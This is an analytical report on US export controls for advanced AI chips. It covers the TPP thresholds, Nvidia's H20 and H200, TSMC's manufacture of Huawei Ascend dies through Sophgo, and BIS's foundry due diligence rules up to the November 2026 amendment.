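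Two smaller Nvidia chips for China came just as close to other limits. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 is much denser, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below the 1,600 floor. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame, two AI chip companies in Shanghai, had also turned to less powerful processors to comply with the US rules, and had sent TSMC the designs in late 2023.

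The H20 has the same 900-gigabyte-per-second link as the H100 because the new test does not limit interconnect speed. When BIS closed the gap that had allowed H800 exports, it also let Chinese buyers once again get the fast interconnect that the 2022 rule had denied them.

### Memory and numbers of chips

TPP is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, which requires enormous amounts of arithmetic, but a poorer guide to how well the chip runs a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations.

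A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20's memory supplies about 4,000 gigabytes a second, enough to read the whole model 57 times, and the H100's supplies 3,350, enough to read it 48 times. Generating a token for a single user requires reading the whole model, so 57 and 48 are the upper limits on tokens per second. On this task the H20 can be almost 20% faster than the H100, which has nearly seven times its TPP. The H20's advantage shrinks or disappears when an operator serves many users at once, because each reading of the model is shared among them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Memory bandwidth has become more important as developers have turned to reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer.

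BIS has addressed memory through separate measures and left TPP unchanged. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, but these covered only memory sold as a separate component. Memory already inside an H20 package was exempt, and Nvidia could keep selling the chip until the government's letter of April 2025, which referred to memory bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip bound for China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Pillsbury, a law firm, defines the second measure as the combined bandwidth between the processor and its memory. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is well inside both limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000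 gigabytes a second, only just qualifies, so BIS may have chosen the limits to fit it. The limits affect only how the agencies review an application, so a chip with slow arithmetic and very fast memory can still fall outside 3A090 altogether.

The number of chips a customer buys also doesn't affect the test. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that 3A090 depends on the performance of a single chip, unlike an older measure for computers that adds up the performance of many. About seven H20s match the arithmetic performance of one H100, and their fast links make it practical to use them together. The buyer has to pay for more hardware, electricity and floor space, but a company with enough money can afford to.

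Other rules fill part of this gap. The supercomputer rule could apply to a large H20 cluster in China if the cluster also met the rule's conditions on volume and knowledge. Each H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so roughly 4,500 of them would reach the 200-petaflop limit. The November 2026 rule on rented computing limits the chips' combined performance to 12 million TPP, and Morrison Foerster say this limit can apply across linked data centres.

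### Why BIS chose this measure

BIS restricts chips based on what they can do, even when the customer is civilian. It argued in 2023 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, makes it much harder to identify purely civilian sales. If an exporter cannot tell how a chip will be used after delivery, regulating its capability is the next best option.

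One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that some do, but said that the most advanced systems, such as hypersonic missiles, depend on advanced chips, as do the supercomputers used to design weapons. BIS also worried about AI models that could help with military planning or cyberattacks, which explains why it chose a measure so well suited to training them.

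BIS said it preferred narrow controls, even if they were more complex, to a much broader ban on the chip trade with China, because it wanted to spare civilian trade. But narrow controls need precise limits, and companies had complained that the 2022 limits were unworkable. The industry had no agreed meaning for the term "operations", and the rule included special counting methods for analogue circuits and artificial neurons. BIS considered writing a manual for exporters, but after consulting its technical advisory committee, it decided to simplify the formula instead.

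A vaguer standard, such as "useful for training advanced AI", would have been harder for Nvidia to design around, but exporters and foundries would have struggled to apply it consistently. With TPP, an engineer can classify a chip from its data sheet in a few minutes. BIS accepted that it would have to review such limits as technology changed, and in practice it has reacted to each new chip that came in just below them.

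### Performance on paper

The test depends on manufacturers reporting their chips' performance honestly, because BIS tells exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This works for Nvidia, which wants its customers to know how fast its processors are. But when a new design is still only a layout, the foundry may have little information beyond what the customer provides. A designer who wants TSMC to make a forbidden chip can understate its clock speed or the number of processing units.

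According to the House Select Committee on China, Huawei obtained millions of controlled dies for its Ascend AI processors from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. Changing the thresholds would not have prevented this, because the Ascend dies already exceeded them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since become less willing to rely on what companies claim. In January 2025 it began presuming that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that since November 2026 foundries can no longer judge a design by the customer's own specifications.

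Finished chips can be tested directly. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class sales to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the stated performance of every shipment before export, and it may do so by testing a sample it chooses. TSMC cannot rely on such a test when it decides whether to accept an order, because the chip has not yet been made.

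## How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei after the ban

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 it made dies, probably more than two million, that ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on any US list at the time.

### The Sophgo orders

Huawei had good reason to want TSMC back. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019. Observers generally assumed that SMIC made its successor, the 910B, and *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, also attributed the new die to SMIC. But SMIC had trouble making it. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. A source told him that only about 16 were fully functional.

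Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, and was better known for low-power AI chips. Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC, according to TechSpot's summary of a Reuters report. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites industry sources who said Huawei used proxy firms like Sophgo to get around the sanctions. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei in a statement on its website. Nobody has published records that trace the dies from one company to the other, so the main public evidence against Sophgo is that the die it ordered matches the one in Huawei's processor.

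TSMC made only part of the finished product. The original Ascend 910 package held an AI processor die, an input/output die, four stacks of high-bandwidth memory and two dummy dies. John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, indicates in a letter to BIS that TSMC exported the Sophgo dies unpackaged, and someone else then added the memory.

A foundry can use a chip's layout to determine the die size, estimate the number of transistors, and identify large repeated blocks such as arithmetic units and memory interfaces. The layout does not show how fast the customer will run the chip or who will eventually buy it.

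The 910B die measures about 666 square millimetres, and published estimates put its speed at around 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives a TPP of about 5,120 and a performance density of 7.7, either of which puts it in 3A090.a. A data-centre die of this size would fall outside 3A090 altogether only if its TPP were below about 2,130 (666 square millimetres times the density limit of 3.2), so Sophgo would have had to understate the speed by more than half. Alternatively, if Sophgo had claimed that the chip was not for data centres, a TPP just under 4,800 would have been enough.

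These calculations use the thresholds that took effect in November 2023. Under the 2022 test, some of the earlier orders might have been lawful if the dies had slow enough links and had really been for Sophgo. What Sophgo told TSMC is not public.

### The teardown

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to analyse them, found the TSMC die inside a 910B. BNN Bloomberg (2024) broke the story on 22 October 2024. TSMC told the US authorities after learning of the discovery, according to a Reuters report cited in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024). TSMC also informed the Taiwanese government, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that it stopped shipments to the customer at about the same time.

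On 18 October, after a news site reported a US investigation, TSMC said it had a "robust and comprehensive export system" for monitoring compliance (Taipei Times, 2024). By one account, it had notified Washington about two weeks before the Bloomberg story. If so, when TSMC made that statement, it already knew its checks had probably failed.

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had analysed the newer Ascend 910C, which also contained TSMC dies. Notebookcheck quotes TSMC's reply that the processor was made with the die analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die". That is plausible, because Huawei could store bare dies and package them later, so finding an old design in a new product does not show that TSMC was still supplying it.

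### How many dies

The main estimates differ by almost a million:

| Source | Dies | Basis | Enough for 910B | Enough for 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 2 million | Government officials | More than 2 million | More than 1 million |
| Lennart Heim, RAND | Nearly 3 million | Chips matching the design Sophgo ordered | Nearly 3 million | Nearly 1.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis | More than 2.9 million | Research on the chip supply chain | More than 2.9 million | More than 1.45 million |

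The last two columns assume that every die works and survives packaging. They differ because a 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so a headline about three million chips may not mean three million finished processors.

The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* identifies CSIS's informants as Taiwanese officials, who said Huawei already had all the dies. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites the same CSIS research but puts the number of finished 910Cs at about 750,000 rather than a million, which implies that about a quarter fail during packaging.

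SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also estimated that Sophgo bought about $500 million worth of wafers, which allows a rough check of the die estimates. At about $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, a commonly quoted price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers with room for four million dies. Two million working dies would mean a yield of 50%, and 2.9 million a yield of 73%. TSMC could plausibly have achieved either with such a large die on a mature process, so we cannot tell from this check which estimate is better. However, a total well above three million is unlikely if the $500 million is about right.

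Politicians' statements add little to these estimates. Moolenaar cited SemiAnalysis for his figure of "millions". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote of "potentially millions" and cited press reports.

### The US response

BIS first acted in November 2024, when it sent TSMC a letter ordering it to halt shipments to China of chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. TSMC told affected customers that it would suspend shipments from 11 November.

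The letter covered chips by node and use, so a low TPP no longer guaranteed that TSMC could ship them. This put orders from Chinese designers who had deliberately stayed within the published limits at risk. But it does not seem to have stopped all such work. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

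On 15 January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List along with 15 other organisations in China and Singapore. BIS accused them of helping Beijing to build an advanced chip industry, but its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), does not mention any order for Huawei. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, but the listing also restricted Sophgo's other suppliers. BIS published the foundry due diligence rule the same day. China's commerce ministry responded that such measures would only strengthen the country's confidence and self-reliance, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Unveils New Rules to Curb Flow of Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

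### The penalty inquiry

In October 2024 TSMC said there was no evidence that it was under investigation, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Six months later, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a settlement could cost $1 billion or more. TSMC replied that it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

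The $1 billion comes from the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, and it fits the estimate of $500 million in wafers. BIS does not always impose the maximum, as the following settlements show:

| Company | Year | Sales | Penalty | Same ratio applied to $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | Over $1.1 billion to Huawei | $300 million | About $135 million |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | About $126 million to SMIC | $252 million | $1 billion |
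| Bosch | 2026 | $72 million to Huawei | $36 million | $250 million |

The Bosch figures come from Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*. BIS reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, but normally only if they do so before the government learns of the violation from another source. TSMC came forward after TechInsights found the die, so it may not qualify for a reduction.

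There is no public sign that the inquiry has ended. TSMC's annual report for 2025 states that it is still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information, much as the previous year's report did. TSMC (2026) lists no export control penalty among its significant contingent liabilities as of 30 June 2026. That omission is weak evidence that TSMC will avoid a penalty, since a company need not list a liability it considers remote or too small to matter.

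Notebookcheck appears to have been mistaken when it wrote that TSMC "got fined $1 billion". When Applied Materials settled in February 2026, the law firm Fenwick ranked its $252 million penalty as the second-highest in BIS history, which rules out a billion-dollar fine by then. In August 2026 Moolenaar still called TSMC's penalty "potential". The usual time limit for civil penalties is five years, so BIS has until 2028 to act on even the 2023 shipments.

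US officials have talked tough about enforcement despite the delay in the case. In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines", and Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, had told senators that reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern". But the US government also wanted TSMC's factories. Also in March, TSMC announced a further $100 billion of investment in the United States, and the US and Taiwan were soon negotiating over tariffs. Those talks could have made officials reluctant to press the case, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

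### What TSMC could have known

TSMC's legal position depends on which rule BIS applies. Under the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew Huawei was involved, which would be hard if Sophgo hid its customer well. Sophgo had its own engineers and products, so it could conceal Huawei's involvement much better than an empty company could, although Warren calls the intermediary a "shell entity" in her letter.

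The advanced computing rule poses a greater legal risk to TSMC, because Sophgo was openly a Chinese company. If the dies exceeded the 3A090 limits, TSMC needed a licence regardless of what Sophgo had told it about their speed. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew it was breaking the law. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report that it could be in violation if a customer's product turns out to be controlled.

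Heim argues that TSMC should not have made an AI design like this for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. This slightly overstates the law at the time, because TSMC could make AI chips for unlisted Chinese customers if the chips stayed below the thresholds. But the argument is persuasive about the warning signs. Sophgo was ordering a very large die on a 7 nm process, apparently in quantities worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its link to Bitmain might have explained a large order, but not such a large die, since bitcoin-mining chips are tiny.

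In its defence, TSMC says that a foundry has limited knowledge of where its chips go and may be unable to verify their performance independently. CSIS's paper on the foundry due diligence rule, co-written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin, also says that customers' false claims are very hard to detect. A chip's layout consists of billions of shapes with no explanation of what they do, and its speed depends on a clock rate that the customer can change. Comparing the layout with Huawei's older designs might not have helped either. Tom's Hardware reported that a 910B die differed significantly from the original 910 and had fewer cores, although it's unclear whether that die came from TSMC.

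This defence would be strong for a chip close to the limit, but the 910B was far above it. To bring its TPP under 2,130, Huawei would have had to run it at about 40% of its normal speed, which makes little sense for such an expensive die. TSMC's failure to question the chip is harder to excuse than its failure to discover that Huawei was behind the order, because its engineers know what clock rates their process allows. If they had examined the arithmetic units, they could probably have seen that the stated performance was implausibly low, and TSMC could then have asked BIS to classify the chip or applied for a licence.

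BIS shares the blame, because it left foundries to apply its test to designs that had no published data sheet. It also gave them little reason to doubt a customer's figures, since a foundry that questioned them risked losing the order. In January 2025 BIS began using transistor counts, which a foundry can check itself, though it could have done so in 2022.

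## How foundries must check their customers

Under Red Flag 19, which BIS introduced in October 2023, a foundry had to suspect that it needed a licence, and investigate, if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This applied whatever speed the customer stated.

The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in January 2025 that this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could order a die just below the mark and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Some contracts also barred foundries from analysing design files.

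The die that Sophgo ordered for Huawei may have been below the threshold. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, Huawei's 666-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion.

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Since 31 January 2025, a foundry has had to assume that an advanced chip is controlled unless it has a particular kind of evidence that it isn't.

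### The presumption

The foundry due diligence rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. BIS chose the node as its starting point because a foundry always knows which process it is using. When a foundry or OSAT wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intended it for data centres.

The part of the presumption about data centres matters because, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 normally falls outside 3A090.a if it was not designed or marketed for data centres. Without this part, TSMC could ship a phone processor simply by pointing out that it was for phones.

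The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so a company that exports finished phones classifies them in the usual way. In practice, the rule applies mainly when a foundry sends dies or packaged chips to the designer or to a packaging company.

For each order, TSMC could work through the January 2025 version like this:

1. Is it a logic chip at the 16/14 nm node or below, or does it have non-planar transistors? If not, there is no presumption.
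2. Is the designer "approved" or "authorised" under the rule? If so, TSMC may rely on the designer's own data sheet or statement of the chip's TPP and performance density. If those figures put the chip outside 3A090.a, they overcome the presumption, however many transistors it has.
3. Will TSMC package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries? If so, TSMC can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
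4. Will an approved OSAT package it? If so, the OSAT can give the same attestation.
5. If none of these applies, TSMC must treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip and obtain any licence that its destination or recipient requires.

The transistor limit depends on the year of export and, from 2027, on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
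|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS left 2028 out of the text. Read literally, it would return the limit to 30 billion transistors that year, though BIS presumably meant the 2027 limit to continue. The last paragraph of the published note has a more serious drafting error. Under that paragraph, foundries should presume that chips are controlled if the package is *below* the limits, which is the opposite of the rule in the rest of the note and in BIS's own explanation.

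The foundry gets the count by adding up the transistors in every logic die in the package that is made at 16/14 nm or below or uses non-planar transistors. A designer therefore can't pass by splitting one large processor into several small dies and packaging them together.

BIS allows foundries to count transistors in two ways. The foundry can multiply each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually overestimates the count, because no real chip is packed that tightly throughout, so a chip that passes is safely below the limit. In borderline cases, the foundry can estimate the number from the layout file with standard design software.

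At commonly quoted densities, a die needs about 330 square millimetres to hold 30 billion transistors at 7 nm, about 140 at 3 nm, and more than 1,000 at 16 nm. Chipmaking machines cannot expose an area as large as the 16 nm die at once, so any single-die 16 nm chip passed the test if TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged it.

### Approved and authorised designers

BIS's first list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm, Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, and less obvious names such as Boeing and Tesla. Its first list of approved OSATs has 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung, and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor.

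A designer that wants to join the list applies to the End-User Review Committee, a group of US government agencies. The committee considers the company's compliance record, its relationships with other companies and the export controls of its home country. The company must also agree to let US officials inspect its premises. BIS doesn't accept applications from companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, because it thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

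Authorised status was a stopgap for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. It was open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe but not Singapore or Malaysia. A company could not qualify if it or its ultimate parent was located in Macau or a D:5 country.

An authorised designer has to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter along with the names and quantities of the chips it supplied. The foundry also completes a form with 21 questions about the customer, including whether its website is hosted in a different region from its address, whether any company in its corporate group has its headquarters in China, whether the order is too large for a company of its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price. BIS treats any "yes" that the foundry can't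 explain as a red flag.

BIS also made vetting useful to companies whose chips do fall under 3A090.a. Under the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, companies can ship controlled chips for development, production or storage without a licence, as long as the recipient is a private company with no location, headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Since January 2025, the exception has covered 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorised company designed them. For example, TSMC can use it to send Nvidia's dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia, but not dies designed by an unvetted start-up.

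### A phone processor and some AI accelerators

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, launched its XRING O1 processor in 2025. TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process, and Xiaomi says it has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres. The January 2025 rule's presumption applies to the chip because of its node, and Xiaomi can't be an approved or authorised designer because it is Chinese. But even at the process's maximum density, a die of that size would hold only about 24 billion transistors, which is below the rule's limit. TSMC could therefore ship the chip to China without a licence if TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged it.

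The result is different for Nvidia's H200, which has 80 billion transistors. Nvidia is an approved designer, so TSMC can use Nvidia's figures, which confirm that the chip is in 3A090.a. TSMC or Nvidia then has to check whether the chip needs a licence for its destination.

Nvidia's figures for the H20 put it outside 3A090.a. That is enough to overcome the presumption, even though the chip has the same large die and far exceeds the transistor limit.

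An unlisted company in Shanghai might design a 7 nm AI accelerator with a die of 600 square millimetres and keep its TPP below 1,600, so that 3A090 does not cover it. TSMC would calculate about 55 billion transistors from the die area, while a count from the layout might give about 39 billion if the chip is as dense as an A100. Both figures exceed the transistor limit, so TSMC would need a licence even though the chip's performance is within the published limits. The January 2025 rule thus added a limit on the size of Chinese AI companies' chips to the existing limits on their speed.

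### The gap of 2025 and 2026

The presumption determines how a foundry classifies a chip, but it doesn't create a licence requirement for any particular country. When BIS wrote the foundry rule, that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. CSIS describes the foundry rule as a supplement to it. A foundry that couldn't overcome the presumption would have needed a licence, or an exception, to ship the chip anywhere.

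The foundry rule and the older licence requirement for shipments to China stayed in force after BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but shipments to other countries posed a difficulty.

Suppose a designer in Singapore, neither approved nor authorised, asks TSMC to send it unpackaged dies. No company on BIS's lists will package them, so the presumption stands and TSMC must classify the dies as 3A090.a. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, TSMC would not have needed a licence to ship 3A090.a chips to a Singaporean company in Singapore. The rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, but BIS had said that it would not enforce it. TSMC could have taken that as permission to ship, or worried that BIS would change its mind. According to Morrison Foerster, it was generally unclear after May 2025 which parts of the rule were still valid.

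This was a weak point in the controls, because Sophgo had also received its dies unpackaged. The headquarters test would require a licence if the Singaporean company had a Chinese parent, but a front company hides its parent, and the foundry rule was supposed to work even when a customer lied. Moolenaar, of the House Select Committee, cited the Sophgo case in a complaint to BIS in August 2026.

BIS also postponed its vetting of designers. Under the original rule, a company could keep its authorised status after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied to become an approved designer. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which took effect on 7 April, moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and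 20 more approved designers.

After the deadline, a company awaiting approval keeps its authorised status only until 180 days after it applied. A company that applies on 31 December 2026 is covered until 29 June 2027, but one that applied on 1 June 2026 would lose its status when the deadline passed unless BIS had approved it by then. Companies that apply early are therefore most at risk from delays at BIS.

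### The November 2026 amendment

On 19 November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption. The most detailed published account is *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times. According to this report, foundries and OSATs can no longer use a transistor count if the designer is located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries for which BIS introduced a licence requirement in the same rule. These designers can use only the route for approved and authorised companies.

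In combination with the rules on who can be approved or authorised, this leaves the following options:

| Designer's location or parent | Ways left to overcome the presumption |
|---|---|
| China or another D:5 country | None, so TSMC needs a licence |
| A D:1 or D:4 country such as Vietnam or Saudi Arabia | Approved status |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Approved status |
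| Taiwan, Japan and most of Europe | Approved or authorised status; packaging by the foundry or an approved OSAT |

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its summary of the rule that it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. A more specific concern is that a Chinese investor could set up a company in South-East Asia, divide an AI processor into chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make them without a licence.

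Foundries had been unable to rely on an unvetted customer's figures since January 2025. In November 2026, Chinese designers also lost the option of having TSMC or an approved OSAT vouch for a chip based on its transistor count. Some press coverage, including *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026), misleadingly presents the later change as the end of foundries' reliance on customers' specifications.

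The November rule also settled much of the uncertainty about licence requirements. BIS formally dropped the worldwide requirement and restored the earlier one for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. The requirement also covers five additional countries, so TSMC now clearly needs a licence or an exception to send the Singaporean designer its unpackaged dies.

The change also seems to have weakened the incentive to become an approved designer. If a Japanese company never applies, TSMC may have to presume that the company's chips are in 3A090.a, but TSMC normally needs no licence to ship them to Japan. The company would mainly have a problem if its dies had to go to a country for which the US requires a licence. Packaging in Malaysia, for instance, would require the manufacturing exception, which BIS kept and which still depends on the designer's status.

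### The order halt

TSMC has said very little about its response. It told Reuters on 20 November that it was aware of the new regulations and would comply with them as applicable, and that it didn't comment on market rumours.

According to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TSMC gave instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. They said Chinese designers would generally have to use 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and their chips could not use HBM or advanced packaging.

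If this is accurate, TSMC has gone further than the presumption requires. Its 28 nm and 40 nm processes use planar transistors, so the presumption doesn't apply to them. TSMC may worry that customers will try to make up for an older process by joining several dies and fast memory in one package. After the Sophgo case it has good reason to be careful, and it would lose little by refusing these unusual orders.

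The same two people said TSMC would look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips are shipped. These checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. BIS's new controls on data centres also require foundries to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, so TSMC probably had to add some of these checks anyway.

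Samsung reacted similarly. The Financial Times reported on 19 November that both companies had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. According to *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper said deliveries would stop while customers applied for licences. Faisal also cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments to several developers, some of them not Chinese, while it reviewed whether they complied with the rules.

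Morales reports that the halt threatens not just AI processors but also chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, because the rule covers the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes, which are about a decade old. The XRING O1 would now need a licence, although its AI unit's advertised speed of 44 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of only about 350 at 8 bits, less than a quarter of the lowest 3A090 threshold.

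The first press reports mention customers applying for licences but don't mention any receiving one. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS allowed a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions, for goods already in transit when the rule took effect. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it in response.

### Whether the rule stops false declarations

The January 2025 rule would have stopped the Sophgo orders if TSMC had applied it correctly. Under the rule, TSMC could not have relied on figures from Sophgo, a Chinese company. The die was too large to pass the transistor test, and TSMC shipped it unpackaged, so TSMC would have needed a licence whatever Sophgo said about the chip's speed or its real customer.

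The rule was much less reliable for smaller chips. BIS thought a chip below the transistor limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but Nvidia's H100 suggests otherwise. It has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. If a designer scaled it down to 29 billion transistors and performance fell in proportion, the TPP would still be about 5,700. The smaller chip would be well above the 4,800 threshold but would pass a transistor test based on a count from the layout.

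Passing the test removes the presumption but doesn't make a 3A090.a chip legal to export. The foundry must again judge the chip's performance itself, so a Chinese customer willing to lie could still have tried to get a controlled chip from TSMC in 2025 or most of 2026. BIS's November 2024 letter might have stopped the order, but a published rule shouldn't have to depend on a private letter to one foundry.

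BIS couldn't have fixed this just by lowering the transistor limit. A chip with the H100's performance per transistor would reach a TPP of 1,600 with about 8 billion transistors, and Xiaomi's phone processor has more than twice that many. Any limit low enough to exclude controlled AI chips would also exclude modern phone processors, which is a strong argument for dropping the test for customers that BIS doesn't trust.

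Under the November amendment, a chip's performance figures no longer affect whether a licence is needed for an openly Chinese customer, so false figures no longer matter in these cases. A company that wants to deceive TSMC now has to lie about who owns it or who designed the chip.

The easiest way to evade these checks may be through a country that BIS trusts. If a Chinese company secretly controlled an authorised designer in Japan or Taiwan, the designer could give TSMC false figures for a die of any size, since no transistor limit applies to authorised companies. TSMC would have to complete the 21-question form, and BIS would see the quantities in the quarterly reports, so a tiny company with a huge order ought to attract attention. But many of the questions are designed to catch crude shell companies, and a front company as well established as Sophgo, with a credible Japanese owner, might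 well go undetected.

The requirement to apply for approval will help once it takes effect, because BIS and other agencies will then examine each company themselves. Ownership is still harder to verify than a transistor count. TSMC can measure a die in its own factory, but to find out who controls a customer, it has to rely on company registers, shareholders' statements and, in difficult cases, intelligence that only governments have.

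The packaging route also has a weakness. A foundry that packages a chip itself must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but the January 2025 text sets no such condition for approved OSATs, one of which, Amkor, has a large plant in Shanghai. BIS presumably thought vetting the company was enough, and Chinese designers have not been able to use this route since November anyway.

### The cost to lawful customers

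The rule requires little of the companies on BIS's list beyond providing figures they already have. BIS expected most of the foundries' business to continue without licences, since approved and authorised designers account for the vast majority of their revenue.

BIS's estimates of the paperwork look too low. In January 2025 it predicted 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 additional requests and reports, which it thought would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. Some reports may be routine, but a foundry could easily spend longer than that on a single question about a customer's ownership.

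Designers in the countries that can no longer use the transistor test face more difficulty. A small company in Singapore or Vietnam could previously get an ordinary 12 nm chip made without dealing with the US government, as long as TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged it. It now has to become an approved designer or depend on a licence or exception when its chips are shipped to a controlled destination. 이 reports that the packaging route had mainly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status, and that South Korean foundries and packaging companies fear losing business. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean.

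At least one designer in these countries, Malaysia's SkyeChip, expects the rule to have no material effect on its business, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*. One company's forecast is weak evidence about the others, especially since the rule would hardly affect a business that mainly licenses designs or uses older processes.

The rules are hardest on Chinese companies that make chips for phones, televisions and cars and have never tried to evade the controls. They can't gain approved status through good behaviour, and BIS no longer gives them a technical standard they can meet at 16 nm or below. For Chinese designs made in foreign foundries, BIS has largely given up its earlier preference for narrow controls that spare civilian trade.

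The harm from this rule will depend on how quickly BIS grants licences. If BIS quickly approves chips with a low TPP, a company like Xiaomi will face delays and legal fees, and BIS will be able to inspect each design before TSMC ships it. If applications wait for months, the rule will be close to a ban, because a phone processor has to be ready when the phone goes on sale and is worth much less a year later.

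## How licences for China were refused, sold and conditioned

The Biden administration's policy was to refuse licences to sell China the controlled American AI processors that TSMC makes. The second Trump administration first extended the licence requirement to a weaker chip, the H20, then offered licences for it in return for a share of the revenue. It later made a similar offer for the much faster H200. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying.

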